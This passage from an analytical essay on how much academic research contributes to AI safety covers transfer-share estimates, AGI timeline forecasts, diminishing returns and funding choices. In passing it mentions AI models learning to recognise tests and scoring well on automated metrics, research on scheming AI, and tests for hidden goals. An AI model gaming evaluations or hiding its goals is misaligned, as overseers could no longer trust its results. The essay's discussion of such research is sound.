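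Vojta Kovařík, who had commented on a draft of the post, thought the main argument against academia was its lack of aim. He asked how much less useful work on a relevant topic would be if the researcher didn't know that AI could pose an existential risk. He wrote that the loss might be only 10%, but that he wouldn't be too surprised by 98%. A 10% loss would reduce 2,340 academics to 2,106 equivalents, and a 98% loss would reduce them to about 47.

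Kovařík didn't conclude that funders should ignore universities. If the loss is near 98%, persuading academics to aim at the problem is extremely valuable. If a tenth of the 2,340 came to understand the problem and lost nothing, while the others still lost 98%, the total would rise from 47 to 276, almost six times as much, without any new hires. If the loss is only 10%, the same campaign would add about 1%. So the less useful someone thinks undirected academic work is, the more reason they have to fund outreach to academics, provided that academics will listen.

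Some academic work may do more to speed up AGI than to make it safe. A higher discount can't represent this harm, because even a 99% discount leaves a small positive contribution. In the worked example, 72,000 academics work on capabilities, and all the relevant work together equals the work of 468 direct researchers. If the average capabilities researcher did harm equal to 0.65% of the good a direct researcher does, the harm would cancel the whole contribution.

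That calculation is relevant to whether academic AI research as a whole has been good for safety. It matters less to a funder, who can't stop the 72,000 and has to consider only what the next grant would change. Leech thought a large and credible academic field of alignment might draw some people away from capabilities work. A grant that did this would reduce capabilities work as well as add to safety research.

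Work that advances both capabilities and alignment still carries this risk. In a comment, Leech relays Ben Garfinkel's point that better ways of specifying rewards help capabilities as well as alignment. A lot of progress on specifying rewards, without progress on ensuring that trained systems adopt the intended goal, could make AI more powerful but no easier to trust. It would be reasonable to discount tests for hidden goals slightly and general improvements in reward design much more.

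### What universities are good at

All these discounts concern the research itself. Universities also train people, which direct organisations have struggled to do at the scale required. Applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about 20-fold in three years, and Transformer reports that its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. If a shortage of supervisors keeps promising people out, a professor may add more to the field by taking on five students than by writing her own papers.

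People disagree about the quality of that supervision. A participant in the discussion of *The role of academia in AI safety* expected universities to mentor students better than non-profits do, on average, but expected the students to spend most of their time on irrelevant problems. Shlegeris had similar doubts about academic supervisors. A supervisor can still teach a student how to design an experiment or find the mistake in a proof, and the student can get ideas about AGI elsewhere.

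A proposal from the same discussion would have specialists define the problems and build benchmarks, and academics solve the problems, as computer vision researchers did after the ImageNet dataset gave them a shared test. An opponent objected that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network, had been well defined for at least two years, and that people outside universities had made a disproportionate share of the progress.

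The essay's author answered that academics had produced SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for explaining a model's predictions. But these methods give after-the-fact explanations, which the commenter working in radiology thought had little value for understanding how models work. The example suggests that academics do respond to well-defined problems, but that the definition has to be the right one, and choosing it may be most of the difficulty.

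Universities have more obvious advantages in policy. Governments attending the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a series of scientific reports on AI safety. Over 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. The report's senior advisers include Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University. A minister who distrusts AI companies may listen to academics like these. This influence doesn't depend on the transfer share, so it could be valuable even if academics never contributed a technical solution.

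Peer review is supposed to be another advantage, and it probably does make arguments clearer, but it is not the same as someone else repeating the work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot study that found no independent verification in any of the papers it examined. None of the papers it sampled on human feedback or mechanistic interpretability evaluated the worst case. Pilot studies are small, but the result is worrying for a field in which rare failures may matter most.

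Silva adds that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. These are cheap and easy to reproduce, but a model that has learned to recognise tests can do well on them. Universities could help by rewarding people who repeat other teams' experiments, but a student usually benefits more from publishing something new.

### The cost of isolation

Universities might matter more if the safety community worked with them. David Krueger told Transformer that most academics regarded alignment as very fringe until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people react to someone recruiting for a religion. She says safety is now a very hot topic in computer science departments.

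Academics and safety researchers outside academia were suspicious of each other. Krueger wrote in 2023 that the latter gave three reasons for not publishing at ordinary machine learning conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, they didn't know how to write the papers, and they were too busy. The first reason does the most harm, because people who talk only to colleagues have no way of learning that someone else solved their problem years ago. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability do this and keep reinventing existing methods.

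Isolation can also affect researchers' conclusions. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on scheming AI with studies in which scientists thought they had taught language to apes. In both cases, a small group of committed people had reason to see what they expected. The paper treats scheming as a serious concern and calls for better evidence. An outside reviewer who doesn't expect AGI soon could help, as long as she reads the experiments before judging them.

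A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Researchers began avoiding projects they might not be able to publish. Academics have less money and fewer chips, but a company's communications department can't stop them from reporting that its product is unsafe.

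Transformer's evidence comes mainly from interviews, which can't show how much all this has slowed the field. In the conference data, most published safety papers now come from people with no known tie to the specialist organisations, which suggests that the isolation is weakening. The data don't show whether the two groups read each other's work, and the dataset's creators suggest studying citations to find out.

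### When AGI might arrive

One participant in the discussion of universities thought academia might solve alignment in 100 years, but that people need a solution in 10. The strength of this objection depends on *timelines*, or forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and serious forecasters disagree by decades.

The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed forecasts of AI progress, gives some of the earliest dates. It predicts two milestones. An *Automated Coder* is an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it is the closer match to AGI.

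The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a large panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of prediction). It counts a system as AGI if it is commercially available, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

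| Source (2026) | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Same update, Eli Lifland | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2030 |
| AI Futures Project, August, Brendan Halstead | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
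| Same survey, superforecasters | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median of 2047 |

Allowing for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't come by 2100, the experts' probabilities of AGI become roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

Some of the gap comes from the definitions, because automating programming is much easier than beating professionals at law, medicine and everything else. The AI Futures forecasts also now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes delays such as OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. But Halstead thinks that once AI also speeds up hardware research, a Top-Expert-Dominating AI is quite unlikely to come more than five years after an Automated Coder. The two groups would still disagree by a decade or more even if they answered the same question.

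Kokotajlo has published a simple calculation that shows where such early dates come from. He estimates that AI currently doubles the speed of programmers at the leading companies, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, so the time needed is

5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives a date of May 2028. If AI currently speeds programmers up by only 20%, the top of the range that METR found in one study, the date moves to spring 2029. If the gain takes ten months to double instead of five, the date moves to early 2030. The assumption that the gain keeps growing exponentially matters more than either number, and no one can check it in advance.

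The two sides' forecasts have erred in opposite directions. The institute's median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey had closed, which suggests that the panel underestimates short-run progress. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, finds that events have moved at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. Kokotajlo's median also moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, so it would be unwise to plan a career around the exact date.

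### What timelines mean for a doctorate

A six-year doctorate that starts in autumn 2026 ends in 2032. On the expert panel's figures, the chance that AGI arrives before then is well below 20%, and the student will probably have decades to use her training. Halstead's figures give a 60–80% chance that an Automated Coder arrives before she graduates, if nobody slows progress down.

The value of the work also depends on when AGI arrives. Christiano's guess that alignment work is about ten times as important if AGI comes within 15 years follows from diminishing returns. If returns are logarithmic, the value of an extra hour is inversely proportional to the total work done by the time AGI arrives. If the field keeps growing by 21% a year, it will be ten times as large in about 12 years, and the total work done will grow at a similar rate. So an hour of work today could easily be ten times as valuable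 if AGI arrives in 2034 as if it arrives in 2046.

This increases the cost of a slow start. Suppose a researcher thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in 3 years, a 30% chance in 10 years and a 40% chance in 30 years. She could start useful work at once or spend two years on courses and applications first. Counting each year of work ten times if AGI comes within 15 years, the immediate start is worth

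0.3 × 10 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 51

and the delayed start is worth 38.2, about 25% less. Without the factor of ten, the delay would cost only 13%. These numbers are illustrative. They imply that university training would have to make her about a third more productive for the rest of her career to be worth the two years, which is plausible for some people and not for others.

In the example, all the value of a doctorate comes after the delay, but doctoral students in machine learning usually publish well before they graduate. A student who joins a group already working on safety may lose little of that time, while one who has to spend years on her supervisor's unrelated grant may lose nearly all of it.

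Publication is a smaller obstacle. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a seventh of the 21 months in Kokotajlo's calculation. Researchers mostly avoid the wait by posting papers online before review. They still have to write the papers, and people who expect AGI within two years may resent the time that takes. But writing also exposes gaps in an argument, which researchers may miss if they skip it.

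Slow work might be worth funding even for someone who expects AGI soon. Advice to governments can matter within months, and established academics are often the people best placed to give it. The case is weakest for a new doctoral programme whose first students would start in 2028, because it would help only if AGI comes fairly late, when each hour of work is worth less according to Christiano's argument.

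### Access to models and automated research

Universities can't train frontier models. Transformer estimates that training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than any computer science department has. Academics also need a company's permission to study how its newest model behaves or what goes on inside it.

Much useful research needs far less computing power. The automated researchers in Anthropic's experiment used a single chip for each training run, which many university groups could afford. But a problem that appears only in the most capable systems, such as Astra's greater control over its written reasoning, may not exist in any model whose internals academics can inspect. A company could therefore make academic work more valuable, while giving up little, by letting outside researchers inspect its models.

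The same experiment raises the possibility that AI systems will do much of the work that academics now do. They are strongest on problems where a benchmark defines success, and the proposed division of labour would give universities this kind of problem. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at judging which research ideas would work, on tasks with checkable answers. If this holds up, a student who spends four years learning to improve benchmark scores may find that the skill has lost most of its value.

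Researchers should be needed for longer in work that has no clear measure of success, because someone has to decide whether a benchmark captures what people care about and check the results that AI systems produce. Halstead suspects that AI's poor judgement and alignment could become the main obstacle to automating programming. If so, academics who can verify large amounts of automated research would become more valuable as AGI approaches. They could start practising on existing unverified papers.

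## Combining the credences into a priority

The three credences are the probabilities that AGI is prosaic, that people can align it, and that agent foundations isn't the only way. Multiplying them usually gives the wrong probability that ordinary academic safety work turns out to be useful, because the three claims overlap and depend on one another.

### Why multiplying fails

Take an illustrative reader who gives 70% to prosaic AGI. She also gives 70% to the claim that people can align AGI in time by some method or other, and 21.5% to the claim that only agent foundations would work. That leaves 78.5% against the last claim, so multiplying gives

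0.7 × 0.7 × 0.785 = 38.5%

One of the two mistakes in the calculation is multiplying 70% by 78.5%, which gives 55%. This is too high. The cases where only agent foundations works (21.5%) are among the cases where people can align AGI (70%), so the probability that empirical work is enough is 70% − 21.5% = 48.5%.

The other mistake is to treat that 48.5% as if it applied equally to every kind of AGI. Experiments on current systems are more likely to be enough if AGI is a larger version of those systems. Suppose she thinks empirical work has a 65% chance of being enough for prosaic AGI and a 10% chance for any other kind. The average is still 48.5%, but the figure that belongs with prosaic AGI is 65%, so the probability she wants is

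0.7 × 0.65 = 45.5%

The two mistakes partly cancel, so if she corrected only the overlap, she would get 34%, which is further from the right answer than 38.5%. She also can't recover the right answer from the overall figures alone, because credences of 70% in prosaic AGI and 48.5% in empirical work being enough are consistent with any joint probability from 18.5% to 48.5%.

### Six cases

Dividing the future into cases that can't overlap is safer. AGI is either prosaic or not, and in each branch either empirical alignment is enough, only agent foundations would work, or no method works in time. The reader gives these three outcomes probabilities of 65%, 5% and 30% if AGI is prosaic, and 10%, 60% and 30% if it isn't.

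These numbers are illustrative, and some are easier to defend than others. A 70% chance of aligning prosaic AGI in time is near the optimistic end of the range consistent with the experiments. The 60% reflects a belief that people facing an unfamiliar kind of AGI would have few relevant experiments to draw on. Someone who expects them to experiment on the new systems just as easily should move much of that 60% to empirical work.

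Each case also needs its own transfer share.

| Case | Probability | Transfer share | Equivalent direct researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prosaic, empirical work is enough | 45.5% | 0.2 | 468 |
| Prosaic, only agent foundations would work | 3.5% | 0.02 | 47 |
| Prosaic, not alignable in time | 21% | 0.05 | 117 |
| Not prosaic, empirical work is enough | 3% | 0.1 | 234 |
| Not prosaic, only agent foundations would work | 18% | 0.02 | 47 |
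| Not prosaic, not alignable in time | 9% | 0.05 | 117 |

The last column uses the base formula with the same illustrative inputs as before, including the 80% discount. The 2% stands for experiments that help theorists check whether their ideal agents resemble real networks. The 5% covers research that shows people the problem early enough for them to hold back. Counting this as transfer stretches the definition, because nobody aligns AGI in those cases.

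Weighting each share by its probability gives an average of 0.113, equivalent to about 265 direct researchers. The first case accounts for 80% of this average. But no single case gives 265, and the true figure is more likely than not to be 234 or less.

The two rows for agent foundations probably understate what universities would contribute. The formula starts from work on the safety of current systems, so it leaves out academic logicians and decision theorists.

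### Which inputs matter most

Raising the credence in prosaic AGI from 70% to 90% increases the academic contribution by 19%, from 265 equivalents to 316. Raising the discount from 80% to 96%, the figure implied by Buck Shlegeris's view of who produces most of the value, reduces the contribution from 265 to 53.

The transfer share in the first case matters about as much as the discount. Nobody has measured it, and raising it from 0.05 to 0.5 would increase the total from 105 to 585. Under these assumptions, the transfer share and the discount matter more than any of the three credences. So even if two people disagree about whether scaling leads to AGI, their main disagreement could be about how much academic work is worth when it isn't aimed at aligning AGI.

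That conclusion depends on how valuable academic work is if AGI is not prosaic. A second set of assumptions has the same probabilities within each branch but ties the research much more closely to current systems. The transfer share is 0.3 if AGI is prosaic and empirical work is enough, zero if only agent foundations would work, and 0.01 otherwise.

| Inputs | First set of transfer shares | Second set |
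| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% prosaic, 80% discount | 265 | 327 |
| 90% prosaic, 80% discount | 316 | 418 |
| 10% prosaic, 80% discount | 112 | 55 |
| 70% prosaic, 96% discount | 53 | 65 |

The step from 70% to 90% still matters far less than the discount. But dropping to 10%, the minimum Christiano gave in 2016, now cuts the total by a factor of six, slightly more than the discount's factor of five. The credence in prosaic AGI matters most to people who are very unsure of it and think current research would be nearly useless for anything else. After the results of 2026, fewer people should be that unsure.

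### What the next researcher is worth

The size of the academic contribution doesn't determine the value of adding to it. For that we need to know how quickly returns diminish. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* uses the standard model, in which

impact = importance × ln(resources)

and the value of one more unit is therefore

importance / resources

With only 200 direct researchers, the next researcher adds 1/200 of the importance. If academics contribute the equivalent of another 265, she adds 1/465, which is 43% as much.

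Suppose each doubling of total effort raises the chance of timely alignment by five percentage points. One more researcher then raises that chance by about 1 in 2,800 if only the 200 count, and by about 1 in 6,400 if the academics count as well. Even the smaller increase is large for a single career, given the stakes, which fits Leech's doubt in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that his result changes the cause's priority.

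Owen Cotton-Barratt has given reasons to expect logarithmic returns in fields that contain many different problems. With logarithmic returns, exponentially growing resources produce steady progress, which is roughly what has happened in several areas. The number of new drugs approved in the US each year has stayed fairly constant while spending has grown exponentially, and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher found a similar pattern in first-rate scientific discoveries.

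However, Cotton-Barratt expects the rule to fail at the start of a field, when returns may be higher, and at the end, when they may be lower. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but closer to the square root in new ones. If alignment is still a new field, the marginal value falls only to the square root of 43%, or about 66%.

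Even the direction of the effect isn't certain, because a very small research area could be at a stage where a second team makes the first more productive. Firms in a competitive market tend to expand until they run out of such increasing returns, because a firm whose costs fall as it grows can undercut the others. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that charities don't face the same pressure, since donors may never learn that a bigger organisation would achieve more per dollar.

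Diminishing returns are also hard to measure. Economists have found that it takes 18 times as many researchers to double the number of transistors on a chip as it did in the early 1970s. But each doubling now adds about a million times as many transistors, so each researcher adds about 58,000 times as many. Alignment has no agreed unit of progress, and whether its returns diminish may depend on the unit chosen.

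The 43% is also based on the average academic contribution, but the contribution differs between cases. If prosaic AGI is alignable by empirical work, academics supply 468 equivalents, and the next direct researcher is worth 30% of what the direct count suggests. If only agent foundations would work, the next researcher who works on agent foundations is worth 81%. Academic work therefore lowers the value of another specialist most in the case where most specialists' work would be useful. Averaging over all six cases gives 51% rather than 43%.

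A funder who uses the 80,000 Hours framework should make this correction only once, because the solvability score already allows for academics. With 265 equivalents at work, doubling the 200 direct researchers achieves about 52% as much as it would without them. Someone who also lowered the neglectedness score would multiply 43% by 52% and wrongly conclude that the next researcher was worth only 22% as much as without the academics.

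### How useful academics change what to fund

Useful academic work makes the next specialist less valuable, but it can make outreach to academics more valuable. The table compares hiring a direct researcher with funding an outreach campaign at different transfer shares. The campaign reaches a tenth of the relevant academics and makes each as useful as a direct researcher, which is an optimistic assumption. The values are relative to a direct hire in a field with no academic contribution.

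| Average transfer share (illustrative) | Relevant academics | Value of one direct hire | Value of the campaign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 234 | 0.81 | 15 |
| 0.113 | 1,326 | 0.43 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 5,850 | 0.15 | 59 |

At the middle share, the campaign reaches 133 people and adds the equivalent of 106 direct researchers. Diminishing returns reduce their value to that of 41 hires in a field without academics. So someone who thinks academic work is very relevant has reason to hire fewer specialists and to spend more on influencing what academics do.

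The second reason holds only if the campaign can reach more people without more effort. A good benchmark or a clear list of open problems takes about the same effort to produce whether 20 groups use it or 500, but the effort of visiting professors one at a time grows with the number visited. The gain from persuading one academic falls with the share, just as the value of a hire does. At the middle share, it is 0.8 × 43%, or about a third of the value of a hire in an otherwise empty field.

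In a later comment on his post, Leech gave another reason to care about the absolute amount of academic work. People planning for AI safety need to know whether "a giant wave of thousands of smart people" is coming. If it is, specialists whose work academics will soon repeat might do better to prepare for the newcomers by writing down what the field has learned or training supervisors.

### Other causes have spillovers too

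The arithmetic supports Ben Todd's reply to Leech that spillovers affect the ranking of causes only if they are unequal. If indirect effort doubled the effective resources of every cause, the marginal value of each would halve and the ranking would stay the same.

Todd expected the correction to be larger for causes that look very small. An extra 265 equivalents cut the marginal value of a field of 200 people to 43%, but would hardly change that of a field of 20,000. He thought counting adjacent work probably makes AI safety look less neglected relative to climate change, but maybe not relative to global priorities research (the study of which problems matter most). That field is also tiny and borrows from large academic fields. More generally, he concluded that extremely neglected causes are not as good as they first appear.

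Large causes also have spillovers, so AI safety loses less value relative to them than it does in its own drop to 43%. If a large cause received half as much indirect effort as direct effort, its marginal value would fall to 67%. AI safety would then lose about 35% of its value relative to that cause. That loss is much smaller than the factors of ten that separate causes on the 80,000 Hours scale.

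### Parts of safety that need each other

Adding 265 academics to 200 specialists assumes that their work is interchangeable. A commenter on Leech's post gave debate and amplification as an example of roughly interchangeable work. Both are proposals for supervising an AI that is stronger than its supervisors, so if one works, the other is less needed. The commenter suspected, however, that inner and outer alignment are both necessary. Outer alignment means choosing the right goal to train for, and inner alignment means getting the trained system to adopt it.

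If AGI is safe only when people solve three independent problems, the chance of solving all three is the product of the individual chances. With chances of 80%, 80% and 10%, that is 6.4%. Raising one of the 80% chances to 90% brings the total to 7.2%, while raising the 10% chance to 20% doubles the total to 12.8%.

*When causes multiply* shows how to divide resources in such cases, using a formula that economists developed for labour and capital. Applied to safety, with E empirical researchers and T theorists, it would be

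progress = A × E^a × T^b

where A covers everything else. The exponents are *output elasticities*: if a is 0.8, then 1% more empirical work produces 0.8% more progress. The best split between the two is a to b. With exponents of 0.8 and 0.2, there should be four empirical researchers for every theorist.

Suppose that 180 of the 200 direct researchers do empirical work and 20 do theory, while the academics' 265 equivalents are all empirical. The best split of the total would be 372 empirical to 93 theory, but the split is 445 to 20, so another theorist adds 5.6 times as much value as another empirical researcher. The next table shows how the academics change the value of each, as a percentage of what it would be without them.

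| How the parts combine (illustrative) | Another empirical researcher | Another theorist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interchangeable, logarithmic returns | 43% | 43% |
| Both necessary, impact proportional to the logarithm of progress | 40% | 100% |
| Both necessary, impact proportional to progress | 83% | 206% |

If theoretical and empirical work are interchangeable, academics make a theorist less than half as valuable. If both are necessary, academics either leave her value unchanged or double it, because the theory has more empirical work to complete. For a funder choosing between the two, whether they are interchangeable or both necessary matters more than any plausible change in the credence that AGI is prosaic.

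A reply to *When causes multiply* argued that diminishing returns usually matter more than multiplication when people compare big global causes. Even a very successful group changes the overall risk of extinction or the level of world poverty by only a small percentage, which hardly affects the value of working on anything else. Theoretical alignment is different because five more people would enlarge a field of 20 by a quarter, so one funder can change the balance substantially.

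The formula also has to be wrong at the extremes, since it implies that empirical work achieves nothing without theory. The reader assigns most of their probability to cases where either empirical work is enough or nothing is. Theory and experiment are clearly complements only if agent foundations is necessary, which has a probability of 21.5%, and even then someone has to connect the theory to the systems people build.

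### Dewey's reasons for funding a long shot

Daniel Dewey faced a similar choice in 2017, when he had a 10% credence that mature agent foundations research would be very helpful. He didn't think the credence alone could determine how much to fund, and he considered three other factors.

The first was *field-building*. Dewey expected most of the value of his funder's technical safety grants to come from increasing the number of people who understand both machine learning and its risks. Few AI researchers were interested in agent foundations, so he was much more enthusiastic about other technical work.

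*Replaceability* favoured theory because other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it, so his support would have made a real difference if theory turned out to matter. *Readiness for funds* also favoured theory, because MIRI could have expanded its theoretical programme with more money, whereas other safety grants took up a lot of the funder's staff time as well.

Dewey concluded that at least some of the work deserved support. He wanted enough of it to keep producing evidence about whether the theory applies to advanced AI, and to give other researchers a chance to find it and be persuaded. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that and was ambivalent about helping it grow.

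A rough calculation shows why 10% can be enough. If returns are logarithmic in each line of research and success in either is equally valuable, the next person in a line is worth

probability that the line succeeds / people already in it

For theory, that is 0.10/20 = 0.005, and for empirical work it is 0.485/445, or about 0.0011. The theorist is therefore worth more than four times as much as the empirical researcher. But if the theory has only a 20% chance of maturing in time, the 10% becomes 2% and the theorist is worth slightly less. A fairly modest disagreement about how quickly the research will mature can therefore reverse the decision.

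The reason others neglect the theory also matters. According to *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, if other funders were rational, well informed and shared our values, they would already have moved money to wherever it did the most good, so low funding would be no reason to give. Dewey's evidence was mixed on whether academics had good reasons to ignore agent foundations.

Two of Dewey's factors have probably become stronger. Theory is even less likely to receive support from elsewhere, because it makes up so little of the safety research at leading conferences, and at least one of the theorists who left MIRI has needed new funding. The case for field-building is as weak as before, because such a small subject introduces few researchers to AI safety.

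### A funder, a doctoral student and a theorist

A funder with the reader's credences should not give general grants to AI departments. The 90,000 academics together contribute more than the specialists, but the average academic contributes only 0.3% of what a direct researcher does. An academic who already works on a relevant topic contributes 20%, and one who does so to align AGI may contribute as much as a direct researcher. A carefully chosen university group could therefore be worth hundreds of times as much per person as the average department.

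She also has to consider what would happen without her grant. Cotton-Barratt notes that research nobody does today will probably get done later, so a grant usually brings a result forward instead of creating it. If academics would find the same method two years later, the grant matters only if people need the method within those two years. This favours topics that few academics work on, such as control, over crowded ones such as interpretability.

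For the doctoral student, finding a supervisor who will let her work on the right problem matters more than the size of academia, which she can largely ignore. The 80% discount applies to researchers who aren't trying to align AGI. If she decides to try, she would count as a direct researcher in Leech's model, even at a university. That choice multiplies the value of her work by five at his discount and by 25 at a 96% discount, whereas the other academics reduce it by a factor of about 2.3.

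A student's own abilities matter too. *Against neglectedness* argues that the 80,000 Hours framework gives too little weight to what a particular person is good at, and that neglectedness is weaker evidence about a cause than even a shallow investigation would be. A student who is three times as good at interpretability as at control might still choose control if it were equally important and a tenth as crowded, but she would learn more from trying both for a few weeks than from counting the papers in each.

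The credence in prosaic AGI matters most to the theorist. Across the six cases, the probability that agent foundations is necessary is 21.5%, and 18 of those percentage points come from the branch where AGI is not prosaic. Raising the credence in prosaic AGI from 70% to 90% cuts the total to 10.5%, which halves the theorist's main reason for working on theory. The same change gives the funder 19% more academic help. The discount applied to academic work matters a lot to the funder but hardly affects the theorist.

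She may still be right to continue. So few people do this work that even a 2% chance of success makes her roughly as valuable as another empirical researcher, and a somewhat higher chance makes her more valuable. If she is much better at proofs than at experiments, she should probably stay. If she is equally good at both and expects AGI within a few years, she would lose little by switching.
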